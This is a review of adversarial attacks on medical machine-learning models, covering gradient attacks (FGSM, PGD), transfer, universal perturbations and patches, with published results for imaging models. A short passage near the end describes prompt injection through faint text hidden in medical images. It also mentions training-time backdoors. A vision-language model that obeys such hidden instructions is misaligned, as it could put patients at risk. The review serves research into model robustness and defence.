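# Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning: imaging, electrocardiograms and brain-computer interfaces

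## How a small change in the input misleads a medical model

An adversarial attack on a medical machine learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have built such attacks against models for medical images, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Some of the EEG models are part of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a computer or other device. The technique grew out of earlier work on spam filters and object recognition, and the mathematics is almost the same for medical models.

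### What a diagnostic classifier computes

A diagnostic classifier takes in numbers and outputs a probability. The input is a grid of pixel values for a greyscale X-ray, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or a series of voltages for an ECG. The model multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the products. A deep network repeats this operation through many layers. A final function converts the resulting score to a probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that probability into a label such as "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) or "no finding".

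In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three typical medical image classifiers. One graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, one detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and one distinguished melanoma from benign moles. The team started each with ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical data.

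Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation on the input, keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixel values to raise the loss.

An adversarial example is a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one so that the model errs, according to the usual definition given in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The change is called the perturbation. To keep it small, experimenters set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they allow to any one pixel or signal sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 lets each pixel change by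 up to about five of the 255 grey steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

### The two standard recipes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and x′ the altered image. The term ∇ₓ L is a list with one entry per pixel, showing whether brightening that pixel a little would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry. It brightens a pixel by ε if brightening would raise the loss, and darkens it by ε if brightening would lower the loss. The attack requires one gradient calculation.

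Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it beside FGSM. With the gradient taken afresh at each step, it runs:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Each iteration of the attack starts from the current version of the image, x⁽ᵗ⁾, computes which way each pixel should move, and moves it by a small step α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the edge of its allowed range. The step size α and the budget ε are separate quantities, but Finlayson and colleagues write ε where Mądry and colleagues write α, which can confuse anyone comparing the two papers.

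To test how reliably PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that their search could have missed isolated points that were far worse. A model that withstands PGD has therefore passed a hard test but has not been proven safe.

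### A worked example

A linear classifier is the simplest kind. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts s into a probability of disease with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). In a hypothetical example, the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and some weights are 0.005 while the rest are −0.005. The patient is healthy, and the unaltered image scores −2, which gives a 12% probability of disease.

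An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. If no pixel is too close to black or white to change by the full 0.02, each change raises the score by 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. Together, the 50,176 changes raise the score by about 5.02, to about +3.02, so the predicted probability of disease is now 95%.

The attacker did not need the full perturbation budget. A change of 0.008 per pixel, about two grey levels, is enough to raise the score to zero, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 50%.

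If every pixel again changes by 0.02, but a coin toss decides whether it gets brighter or darker, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of 50,176 random signs typically has a size of about 224, the square root of 50,176, so the score moves by roughly 224 × 0.0001, or 0.02. The probability stays at 12%. The earlier change was the same size at every pixel but had 224 times the effect on the score.

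Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, the aligned change moves the score by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget per pixel, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, provided the weights do not shrink to compensate. For a linear classifier of this kind, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. When they tried it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a large budget of 0.25, but the images were nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them after the change.

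### Deep networks are not linear

A real diagnostic network passes its inputs through many nonlinear layers, so an attacker cannot tell from a list of weights whether to raise or lower each input value. Researchers dispute whether the linear picture still explains the weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) guessed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adversarial examples were rare pockets scattered densely through the space of possible images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, so linear attacks that need little computation ought to work on them. FGSM made one of their deep networks misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. When they varied ε along the attack direction, the wrong answers filled broad continuous stretches, which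 fits badly with scattered pockets.

Later measurements went against the strict version of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and reported that the two images lie in different linear regions, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. This is strong evidence against treating the network as a single linear function between the two images. It does much less to undermine the arithmetic above, in which thousands of coordinated nudges add up where random ones cancel. The bending is also a reason to prefer PGD over FGSM, since the best direction can change along the way and PGD recomputes it at every step.

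Random noise also does less harm than adversarial changes in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, enough to make them hardly readable, and still got correct labels for 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left the attacked networks with no correct labels.

### Access, transfer and other forms of attack

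FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradient, so they require access to the model. An attack computed with full access is called a white-box attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions but recommends them for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

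The term "black-box" can understate what an attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels, and can make a fair guess at the kind of data used to train it. With that knowledge, an attacker can train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes this method in the same terms.

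Adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer, so an attacker can use their own model to attack someone else's. To measure transfer, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They made examples that fooled the first network every time. The second network, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of them wrong, and the third got 5.9% wrong, against roughly 2.5% for random noise of similar strength. Enlarging the perturbation from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise at 0.1 still caused under 3% errors. Transfer is therefore partial and weaker when the attacker's data differ from the developer's, but a somewhat larger perturbation restores much of it.

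Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by saying that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that misleads one also misleads the others. Their own test only partly supported this. When a simple linear model and the deep network both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a very different kind of model and the deep network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that transfer also occurs between types of model, including decision trees and other methods that don't use neural networks, and reported black-box attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

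Substitute models may be easier to build in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues observed that most successful medical image models start from the same few pretrained networks, and they expected many designs to be public for transparency.

Three other forms of attack change what the attacker has to prepare:

- A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools the model on many different inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found such changes for leading image networks, and found that they carried over from one network to another. An attacker could compute one in advance, before seeing any particular patient's image.
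- An adversarial patch is a visible, sticker-like region that fools the model wherever it sits in the image. The limit here is on the area and not on the size of the change, so the pixels inside may take any value.
- A backdoor is a hidden rule planted during training, which makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training data and later to the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control over both.

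### What is not an attack

Medical models fail for many reasons that involve no attacker, including random sensor noise. As the coin-toss calculation shows, such noise rarely misleads a model the way a computed perturbation does, because it has no preferred direction relative to the model's weights. Heavy noise can still ruin a diagnosis by hiding the disease.

A new scanner, or a patient population unlike the one in the training data, can make a model much less accurate. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguished this kind of drift in the data from changes made by an adversary. Drift happens whatever classifier is in use, but an adversary tailors changes to the classifier and computes new ones when the defender replaces it. Good accuracy at a second hospital is therefore evidence that a model can handle drift, but hardly any evidence that it can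 withstand attacks.

A fraudster could also submit another patient's scan instead of altering the real one, but Finlayson and colleagues explain why this is easier to catch. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same image under another name. An image with an adversarial perturbation would pass both checks because it keeps the patient's distinctive features.

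An attacker can also alter a scan by adding or removing a tumour. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, distinguish this from adversarial attacks because it changes what the image shows and could also deceive a doctor. They consider it harder to do, because it takes a large training set and the result may still look unrealistic, whereas an image with a small bounded perturbation is sure to look realistic.

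### Four questions for any attack study

Published success rates run close to 100% in some experiments, and such a figure means little until the reader knows the conditions. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. For medical studies it helps to turn this into four questions:

1. What does the attacker know?
2. What can the attacker touch?
3. Would a person notice?
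4. Was the test digital or physical?

An attacker's knowledge of the target model can range from full (white-box) to little or none (black-box). White-box results measure the worst case, and Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box setting more realistic for medical image systems. A study that trains its substitute model on exactly the same data as the target falls somewhere between the two, even if its title describes the attack as black-box.

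An attacker may know every weight in a model and still be unable to alter the file that reaches it. Vassilev and colleagues list the kinds of control an attacker may have, including control over the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs at the time of use, or just the ability to submit queries. For FGSM and PGD, the attacker must change the input after the last time anyone checks it. In billing, the attacker may be the person who submits the scan. An outsider would first have to break into the hospital's network.

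The budget ε is only a proxy for what people can perceive, and Mądry and colleagues themselves called for better measures. An expert might spot a faint texture on smooth tissue that would be invisible in a photograph of a street. Detection also depends on whether anyone checks the images, and which ones they check. Finlayson and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters only borderline images would be hard to catch by expert review, because radiologists disagree about such images even on well-defined tasks.

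In a digital test, the experimenter edits the stored numbers, whereas in a physical test the change must be made in the real world, for example on the skin or at the electrode, and survive being recorded. Physical attacks on self-driving cars must cope with shifting light and angles. Finlayson and colleagues argue that physical attacks are easier in medicine in this respect, because staff take images in fixed positions with set exposures. This argument is reasonable for a photograph of a mole but weaker for an X-ray, where someone would still have to get a precise pattern into the beam.

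### From spam filters to scans

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004 and call it a misconception that it began with the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, as many papers state. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues studied spammers who added innocent words to their messages to get past naive Bayes filters. These filters add up the evidence from each word, just as the linear sum in the worked example adds up the contribution of each pixel. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the smallest set of changes that would bring a message under the threshold, assuming the spammer knew the filter completely. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter without such knowledge. Researchers had therefore distinguished white-box from black-box attacks well before deep learning became the dominant method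 in image recognition.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. Their method searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a model give it a label of the attacker's choosing. They applied it to a series of photographs that the model had recognised correctly, and the model labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The search was slow, but a year later the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produced adversarial examples quickly enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to include them in training as a defence, now called adversarial training.

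Research on adversarial attacks extended to medicine in 2018. That April, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of a computer-vision algorithm that could diagnose disease without a clinician's input. Finlayson and colleagues cited the decision in their paper, where both white-box and black-box attacks succeeded against all three of their classifiers. The same year, groups led by Paschali and by Taghanaki published attacks on chest X-ray models, and Paschali's group also attacked brain MRI models.

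## Laboratory attacks on imaging models

Later studies of medical images often reuse the datasets that Finlayson and colleagues chose in 2018, and some also divide the data the same way, so this section starts with their experiment. Several of its numbers are also easy to read too much or too little into.

### Three classifiers under attack

The team took its retinal photographs from a Kaggle competition, its chest X-rays from the ChestX-Ray14 collection, and its images of moles and melanomas from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The retinal model had to detect diabetic eye disease of grade 2 or worse, the level at which a patient needs a referral.

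Besides accuracy, the team reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick case above a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the model ranks every sick case below every healthy one. On unaltered images, the eye, chest and melanoma models scored 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858. The eye and chest models came close to leading published results, and the melanoma model fell somewhat short of them.

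Finlayson and colleagues then ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02 to push every image towards the wrong label. In separate tests, they pasted patches onto the images. The table gives the accuracy they measured in each condition.

| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
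| Patch made from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

White-box PGD also brought the AUROC to 0.000 on all three tasks. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100.0%, higher than their confidence on the unaltered images. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught practically none of these errors.

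The second PGD test was only loosely black-box, because the substitute model had the same design and pretraining as its target and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, was trained on the same medical data. An outsider would have to guess or find out all of this to attack as successfully.

The patches required a different computation, which Finlayson and colleagues took from earlier work on photographs:

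p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch, A pastes it onto image x at location l with rotation and scaling t, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. The program adjusts the patch to make that label as likely as possible, on average, across many images, locations and angles.

Any patch hides part of the picture, and this alone could lower accuracy. As a control, the team pasted in real images, choosing the ones that the model had most confidently assigned to the desired class. These did much less damage than the computed patches, which left the AUROC at 0.004 or less in every test. On chest X-rays, however, the control still lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing, even though accuracy was 92.1%. Both figures can hold only if one label is far more common than the other in the test set, so that a model can usually be right by giving the common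 answer.

Finlayson and colleagues judged by eye that the PGD perturbations were imperceptible. All their tests were digital. They suggested that someone could fix a patch to a camera lens, but did not try it.

### Are medical models easier to fool?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical models are more vulnerable than models of everyday photographs. They rebuilt the same three tasks with ResNet-50 and found that a budget of 1/255, about one grey level, was enough for white-box attacks to succeed nearly always. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinas and X-rays and 0.43% on skin images. Even one-step FGSM reduced it to 1.15% on retinas, 1.90% on X-rays and 30% on skin images. They wrote that attacks on photographs often need a budget of more than 8/255.

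Ma and colleagues offered two explanations, one about the images and one about the networks. For the images, they drew saliency maps, which mark the regions where changing the pixels affects the loss most. In some medical images these regions were much larger than in photographs, which gives an attacker more pixels worth changing. They attributed the larger regions to biological texture, which can make a model sensitive to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They called this only a partial explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

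They gave more weight to the explanation about networks. ResNet-50 came out of research on sorting large collections of photographs into many categories, and a task like "pneumothorax or not" may need far less capacity. At an intermediate layer of the network, medical images produced simple patterns where photographs produced complicated shapes. Ma and colleagues then measured the loss around individual images as they moved each image in two directions at once:

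x′ = x + ε₁·g + ε₂·g⊥

The direction g came from the target's gradient and g⊥ from the gradients of separately trained models. The researchers increased both ε values from 0 to 8/255. The loss climbed steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs. A small step is enough to change the answer where the loss is steep. The researchers attributed the steepness to networks too complex for the task.

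The comparison with photographs is weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, but the figure of 8/255 comes from another paper's targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two labels, but when there are hundreds, forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any error.

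Their own results support this. They trained X-ray models with two, three and four possible labels and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.3/255. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 16.3% with two labels, from 90.0% to 10.1% with three, and from 84.3% to 3.0% with four. Lower starting accuracy explains some of the difference between the models, but more labels do seem to make an untargeted attack easier. An untargeted attack on a photograph model would therefore probably need a smaller budget than 8/255, and the gap would shrink.

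Another problem is that Ma and colleagues' X-ray model had an AUROC of only 0.61 before any attack, despite an accuracy of 94%. The model of Finlayson and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.937. Unless Ma and colleagues calculated the AUROC from yes-or-no labels, which would lower it, their model could hardly tell sick patients from healthy ones.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, nevertheless repeats the claim from an earlier survey, on the grounds that medical images are highly standardised and that their foreground and background look alike.

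### How closely the substitute must resemble the target

The black-box attacker in the 2018 experiment had a near copy of the target model. Bortsova and colleagues removed the similarities between the two models one at a time. They used the same public sources of retinal photographs and chest X-rays as the 2018 experiment, and added 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue used to detect the spread of breast cancer. They tested two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They also split each development set into halves with no patients in common, so that the target and substitute models could be trained on images from different people.

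Their perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. To check that the perturbation's pattern mattered and not just its size, they randomly shuffled its pixel values. On retinal images, FGSM lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version left it at 0.85.

The next table gives the AUROC of a target model pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. In every row, the target and substitute models were trained on the same medical data, and each figure is an average over FGSM and PGD attacks.

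| Attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same design, not pretrained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different design, not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

In the retina column, changing only the substitute model moves the result from a completely reversed ranking to nearly normal performance, for the same kind of target and the same budget. The 0.01% accuracy that Finlayson and colleagues reported on retinas is at the end of that range where the attack is strongest and all the conditions favour the attacker.

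Pretrained models of the same design start from identical weights, so they may end up alike and be vulnerable to the same attacks. But pretraining also helped attacks between different designs, which cannot share weights. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained models keep some of the features they learned from photographs, and so make similar mistakes. The size of the effect fits this explanation. Pretraining raised the clean AUROC a lot on retinas (from 0.86 to 0.94), slightly on X-rays (from 0.75 to 0.78) and not at all on lymph nodes, and the boost to attacks followed the same order. On lymph nodes, pretraining weakened attacks between two models of the same design. The AUROC under attack was 0.61 with pretraining and 0.41 without.

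The attack was also weaker when the substitute model was trained on different data from the target. For retinal models of the same design without pretraining, the target's AUROC under attack was 0.44 when the substitute was trained on the same half of the dataset, 0.56 when it was trained on the other half, and 0.75 when it was trained on only half of that other half. For lymph node models, switching to the other half raised the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.67. Both halves came from the same source, so data from another hospital would probably weaken the attack further.

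Bortsova and colleagues tested whether using a small private dataset and no pretraining would protect a model, with targets trained on 5% of the data. The attack barely affected the retinal model without pretraining, lowering its score from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model that scores 0.61 on clean images is of little use. The pretrained retinal model scored 0.88 on clean images and 0.13 under attack from a pretrained substitute of the same design.

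These results also weaken the claim by Ma and colleagues that medical models are especially easy to attack. Perturbations in the black-box setting became visible before they did most of their damage, and Bortsova and colleagues concluded that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack" in that setting. At 2.5 grey levels, they could already see a faint disturbance on X-rays but almost nothing on images of retinas or tissue. A perturbation budget that works better on one type of image may also be easier to see on that type, which makes comparisons between fields unreliable. The claim still applies to attackers with full access to the model, but how much easier medical models are to attack is uncertain even then.

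### One pattern for every image

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested how well universal perturbations work on medical images. They used skin images with seven possible diagnoses, chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans with four possible diagnoses. OCT scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They trained seven network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, on each type of image.

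Their program starts from a blank pattern. It takes a training image at random, uses FGSM to find a small change that misleads the model on that image, and adds the change to the pattern. It then moves to the next image, keeping the pattern's total size under a limit. Hirano and colleagues set the limit at 4% of the size of an average image for skin images and X-rays, and 6% for OCT.

The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when the pattern is added, was 92.2% for Inception-v3 on skin images, 81.7% on X-rays and 70.2% on OCT. Random patterns of the same size changed 14.1%, 2.4% and 1.0% of the labels. The other network designs gave broadly similar results, except for two VGG networks whose fooling rates stayed near 50% on X-rays. Under one version of the attack, one of these networks labeled nearly every image pneumonia and the other labeled nearly every image normal. Because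 half the test images were healthy and half were not, giving every image the same label results in a fooling rate of about 50%.

Attacks also pushed other models towards a single label. Inception-v3 labelled most attacked OCT scans as choroidal neovascularisation, a growth of abnormal blood vessels under the retina. A clinic would probably notice if nearly every patient received the same diagnosis, so an attacker would have to exploit this tendency sparingly.

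Hirano and colleagues also made patterns that push images towards a chosen label, with success rates above 80%. These rates overstate the patterns' effect, especially for ordinary moles, because about 10% of images were labelled melanoma and 65% were labelled ordinary moles even without the patterns.

A fixed pattern has to be stronger than one computed for a single image. In the version of the attack that limits the change to each pixel, the 4% limit for skin images and X-rays is roughly 10 grey levels and the 6% limit for OCT is roughly 15, whereas Ma and colleagues needed only one. Hirano and colleagues described the altered images as almost imperceptibly different from the originals, but Bortsova and colleagues saw a faint disturbance on X-rays at only 2.5 levels. Some patterns are harder to see than others at the same strength, and only a test with people who read these images could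 show how noticeable the changes are.

Attackers might not need medical scans, which hospitals keep private, to compute a universal perturbation. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) showed that perturbations made from everyday photographs also work against medical models whose developers started from pretrained networks. This fits the idea that such models keep features from their earlier training.

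### Pathology slides and a different kind of network

All the models discussed so far are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and combine local edges into larger shapes. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square pieces and computes how each piece relates to all the others. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) asked whether this design makes a model harder to fool.

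Researchers trained a ResNet and a transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides from 897 patients, and tested both on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. On clean slides the models performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958. Under PGD attacks at three very small budgets, the ResNet's AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, and the transformer's fell to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827. The difference at the smallest budget could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). On a harder task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 on clean slides to 0.000 at the largest budget.

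Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran six kinds of attack on 450 small images cut from the kidney slides and counted how often each succeeded. PGD succeeded 14.4% of the time against the ResNet at a perturbation limit of 0.00025, and equally often against the transformer at 0.0015. The sixfold difference in perturbation is a useful margin, but it is less than one order of magnitude, and the researchers described transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust".

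An attacker could also use a larger perturbation budget. At 0.1, PGD succeeded in 64.0% of cases against the ResNet and 60.9% against the transformer. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues gave this little practical weight because they considered 0.1 to be at the limit of what people can see. But in their blinded test, observers began to notice the perturbation only at 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. By that measure, an attacker could remove most of the transformer's advantage without observers noticing.

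They traced the difference to the transformer's smaller gradients, which mean that changing a pixel has less effect on the answer. They also found that the transformer's internal representation kept the cancer types in tighter, more widely separated groups, and that these groups held together better under attack.

To rule out size as the explanation, they added a third model, BiT, which resembles the ResNet but has more parameters and more pretraining. If Ma and colleagues are right that oversized networks are fragile, BiT should do worse than the ResNet. At the 0.0015 budget, AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, succeeded more often against BiT than against the ResNet (56.9% vs. 48.7%), but PGD succeeded less often (45.6% vs. 50.2%). BiT's extra pretraining also makes the comparison harder to interpret.

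Pathology has since moved to foundation models, which are large networks trained on up to millions of slides and then used for many tasks. Most of them are transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* targets these models and points out that an attacker can exploit the links between all parts of an image that give a transformer its wide view. Using a transformer makes an attack harder but does not reliably prevent one.

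### When the scan itself comes out wrong

Attacks on image reconstruction can make the picture itself wrong, whereas attacks on classifiers produce a wrong label for a picture that still looks right. An MRI scanner records frequency measurements, known as k-space, and a computer turns them into an image. To save time, hospitals can take fewer measurements than the image requires. Many different images then fit the data, as *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains, and the software has to choose among them using assumptions about what bodies look like. In older methods, people wrote these assumptions down as mathematical rules, while newer methods use neural networks that learn them from past scans.

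According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Antun and colleagues attacked newer image-reconstruction networks by adding tiny, almost undetectable perturbations to the k-space measurements, which caused severe artefacts in the finished images. They also found that a small real change in the body, such as a tumour, may not appear in the reconstruction at all. This second failure is arguably worse, because a radiologist may recognise a streaky image as faulty and order another scan, but would have no reason to suspect a clean image with a missing tumour.

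The same review reports that Darestani and colleagues found the older methods sensitive to such perturbations too, and that the neural networks held up better. This weakness is therefore not a reason for hospitals to go back to the older methods. Part of it may come from scanning with too few measurements, whichever method fills the gaps.

An attacker would have to alter the raw measurements before reconstruction, which requires access to the scanner or the computer beside it. That is harder than editing a finished image file, but a doctor who checks the image would see the attacker's version.

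### A CT quality-control network in 2026

White-box attacks still work on newly published medical networks. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026), Balli, Stendardo and colleagues attacked a network that judges image quality. Hospitals want to use as little radiation as possible in a CT scan, but too little makes faint objects disappear in the noise. To find the right setting, staff can scan a plastic test object with small inserts and ask people how well they can see the inserts. The network replaces those people. It gives each image a confidence score from 0 (no insert) to 3 (certainly an insert) and marks where the insert is.

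Balli and colleagues used 30,000 images of such a test object, with inserts 3 to 7 mm wide, taken at eight radiation settings. With one-step FGSM, they changed the confidence score in up to 75% of images, using perturbations they judged invisible. The marked position was harder to change, with success rates of about 25% for small perturbations and 42% for moderate ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower method that searches for the smallest change that works, succeeded in 52% of cases for the score and 55% for the position.

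The experiment used no patient scans, and the 75% success rate is a loose measure because an attack counted as successful if it changed the score at all. A drop from 3 to 2 counted the same as a drop from 3 to 0. But the figure may also be too low as an estimate of the worst case. Bortsova and colleagues cite a standard check for such experiments, which is that an attack with many steps should beat a one-step attack when the attacker has full access to the model. Here the many-step attack did worse on the score. The two methods limit the perturbation differently, so this doesn't prove a fault, but a better-tuned attack might well exceed 75%.

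Balli and colleagues also looked for traces of the attacks by comparing 93 statistical features in 723 pairs of original and altered images. Overall brightness and contrast hardly changed. The clearest difference was in ClusterShade, a measure of fine texture, which rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the score. This suggests that the network relies heavily on fine texture, as Ma and colleagues had suspected of medical models in general.

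A mistake by the network could lead to wrong diagnoses only indirectly. If it overrated the image quality, a hospital might set the radiation too low and scan many patients at that setting.

### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model answers plain-language questions about images, and its image input is vulnerable to the same gradient attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on two freely available models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both answered fewer questions correctly. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on clean images, but its accuracy fell less under attack, so a high score on a standard test does not guarantee resistance.

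Their questions came from a general collection, not a medical one. Medical vision-language models use the same kind of image input, so they are probably vulnerable too, but this is an inference and doesn't show how far their accuracy would fall.

Vision-language models also have a weakness that classifiers lack. Because they can read text in images, an attacker can hide an instruction there, for instance in very small or faint letters, and the model may follow it as though the user had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to medical images.

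To carry out this attack, an attacker only has to be able to alter the image and guess how the model will respond to the words, without gradients, a substitute model or knowledge of the weights. The perturbation budget is a poor measure of the attack's harm, which depends on what the words mean rather than how much the pixels change. Training against PGD does not prepare a model to ignore written instructions.

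### Ordinary image degradation

Models also fail on images that nobody has tampered with. Cui, Huang and colleagues measured this for large medical models in *MedFM-Robust* (May 2026) by simulating 40 kinds of image degradation. Twelve of these, such as blur, noise and file compression, can affect any image. The other 28, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT or uneven staining of a tissue slide, are specific to medical images. The team set five levels of severity for each kind, using a standard measure of similarity to the original image on which identical images score 1. The mildest level scored 0.90 to 0.98 and the worst 0.50 to 0.59, which means much of the damage would be easy to see.

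The results varied widely by model and task. On medical questions about images, Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, and lost 36.1 percentage points under attack. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about an eighth of that. Newer versions have since replaced both of these general-purpose models. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points on the questions, but its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3% when it had to draw a box around a structure named in the question. Image captions seemed hardly affected, but Cui and colleagues scored them by how much their wording overlapped with a reference caption, and a caption that wrongly added the word "no" before a finding would lose very little on that scale.

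Among models that outline organs or tumours, those adapted with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance as those retrained in full. Nine of the 15 most damaging kinds of degradation were specific to medicine, so a general test of blur and noise would miss many of them.

Cui and colleagues averaged over 40 disturbances that arise independently of the model, not attacks computed against it. MedGemma's small drop in performance on questions is therefore encouraging for clinics with blurry scans, but it is not evidence that the model would withstand a PGD attack.

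### From public datasets to a product in use

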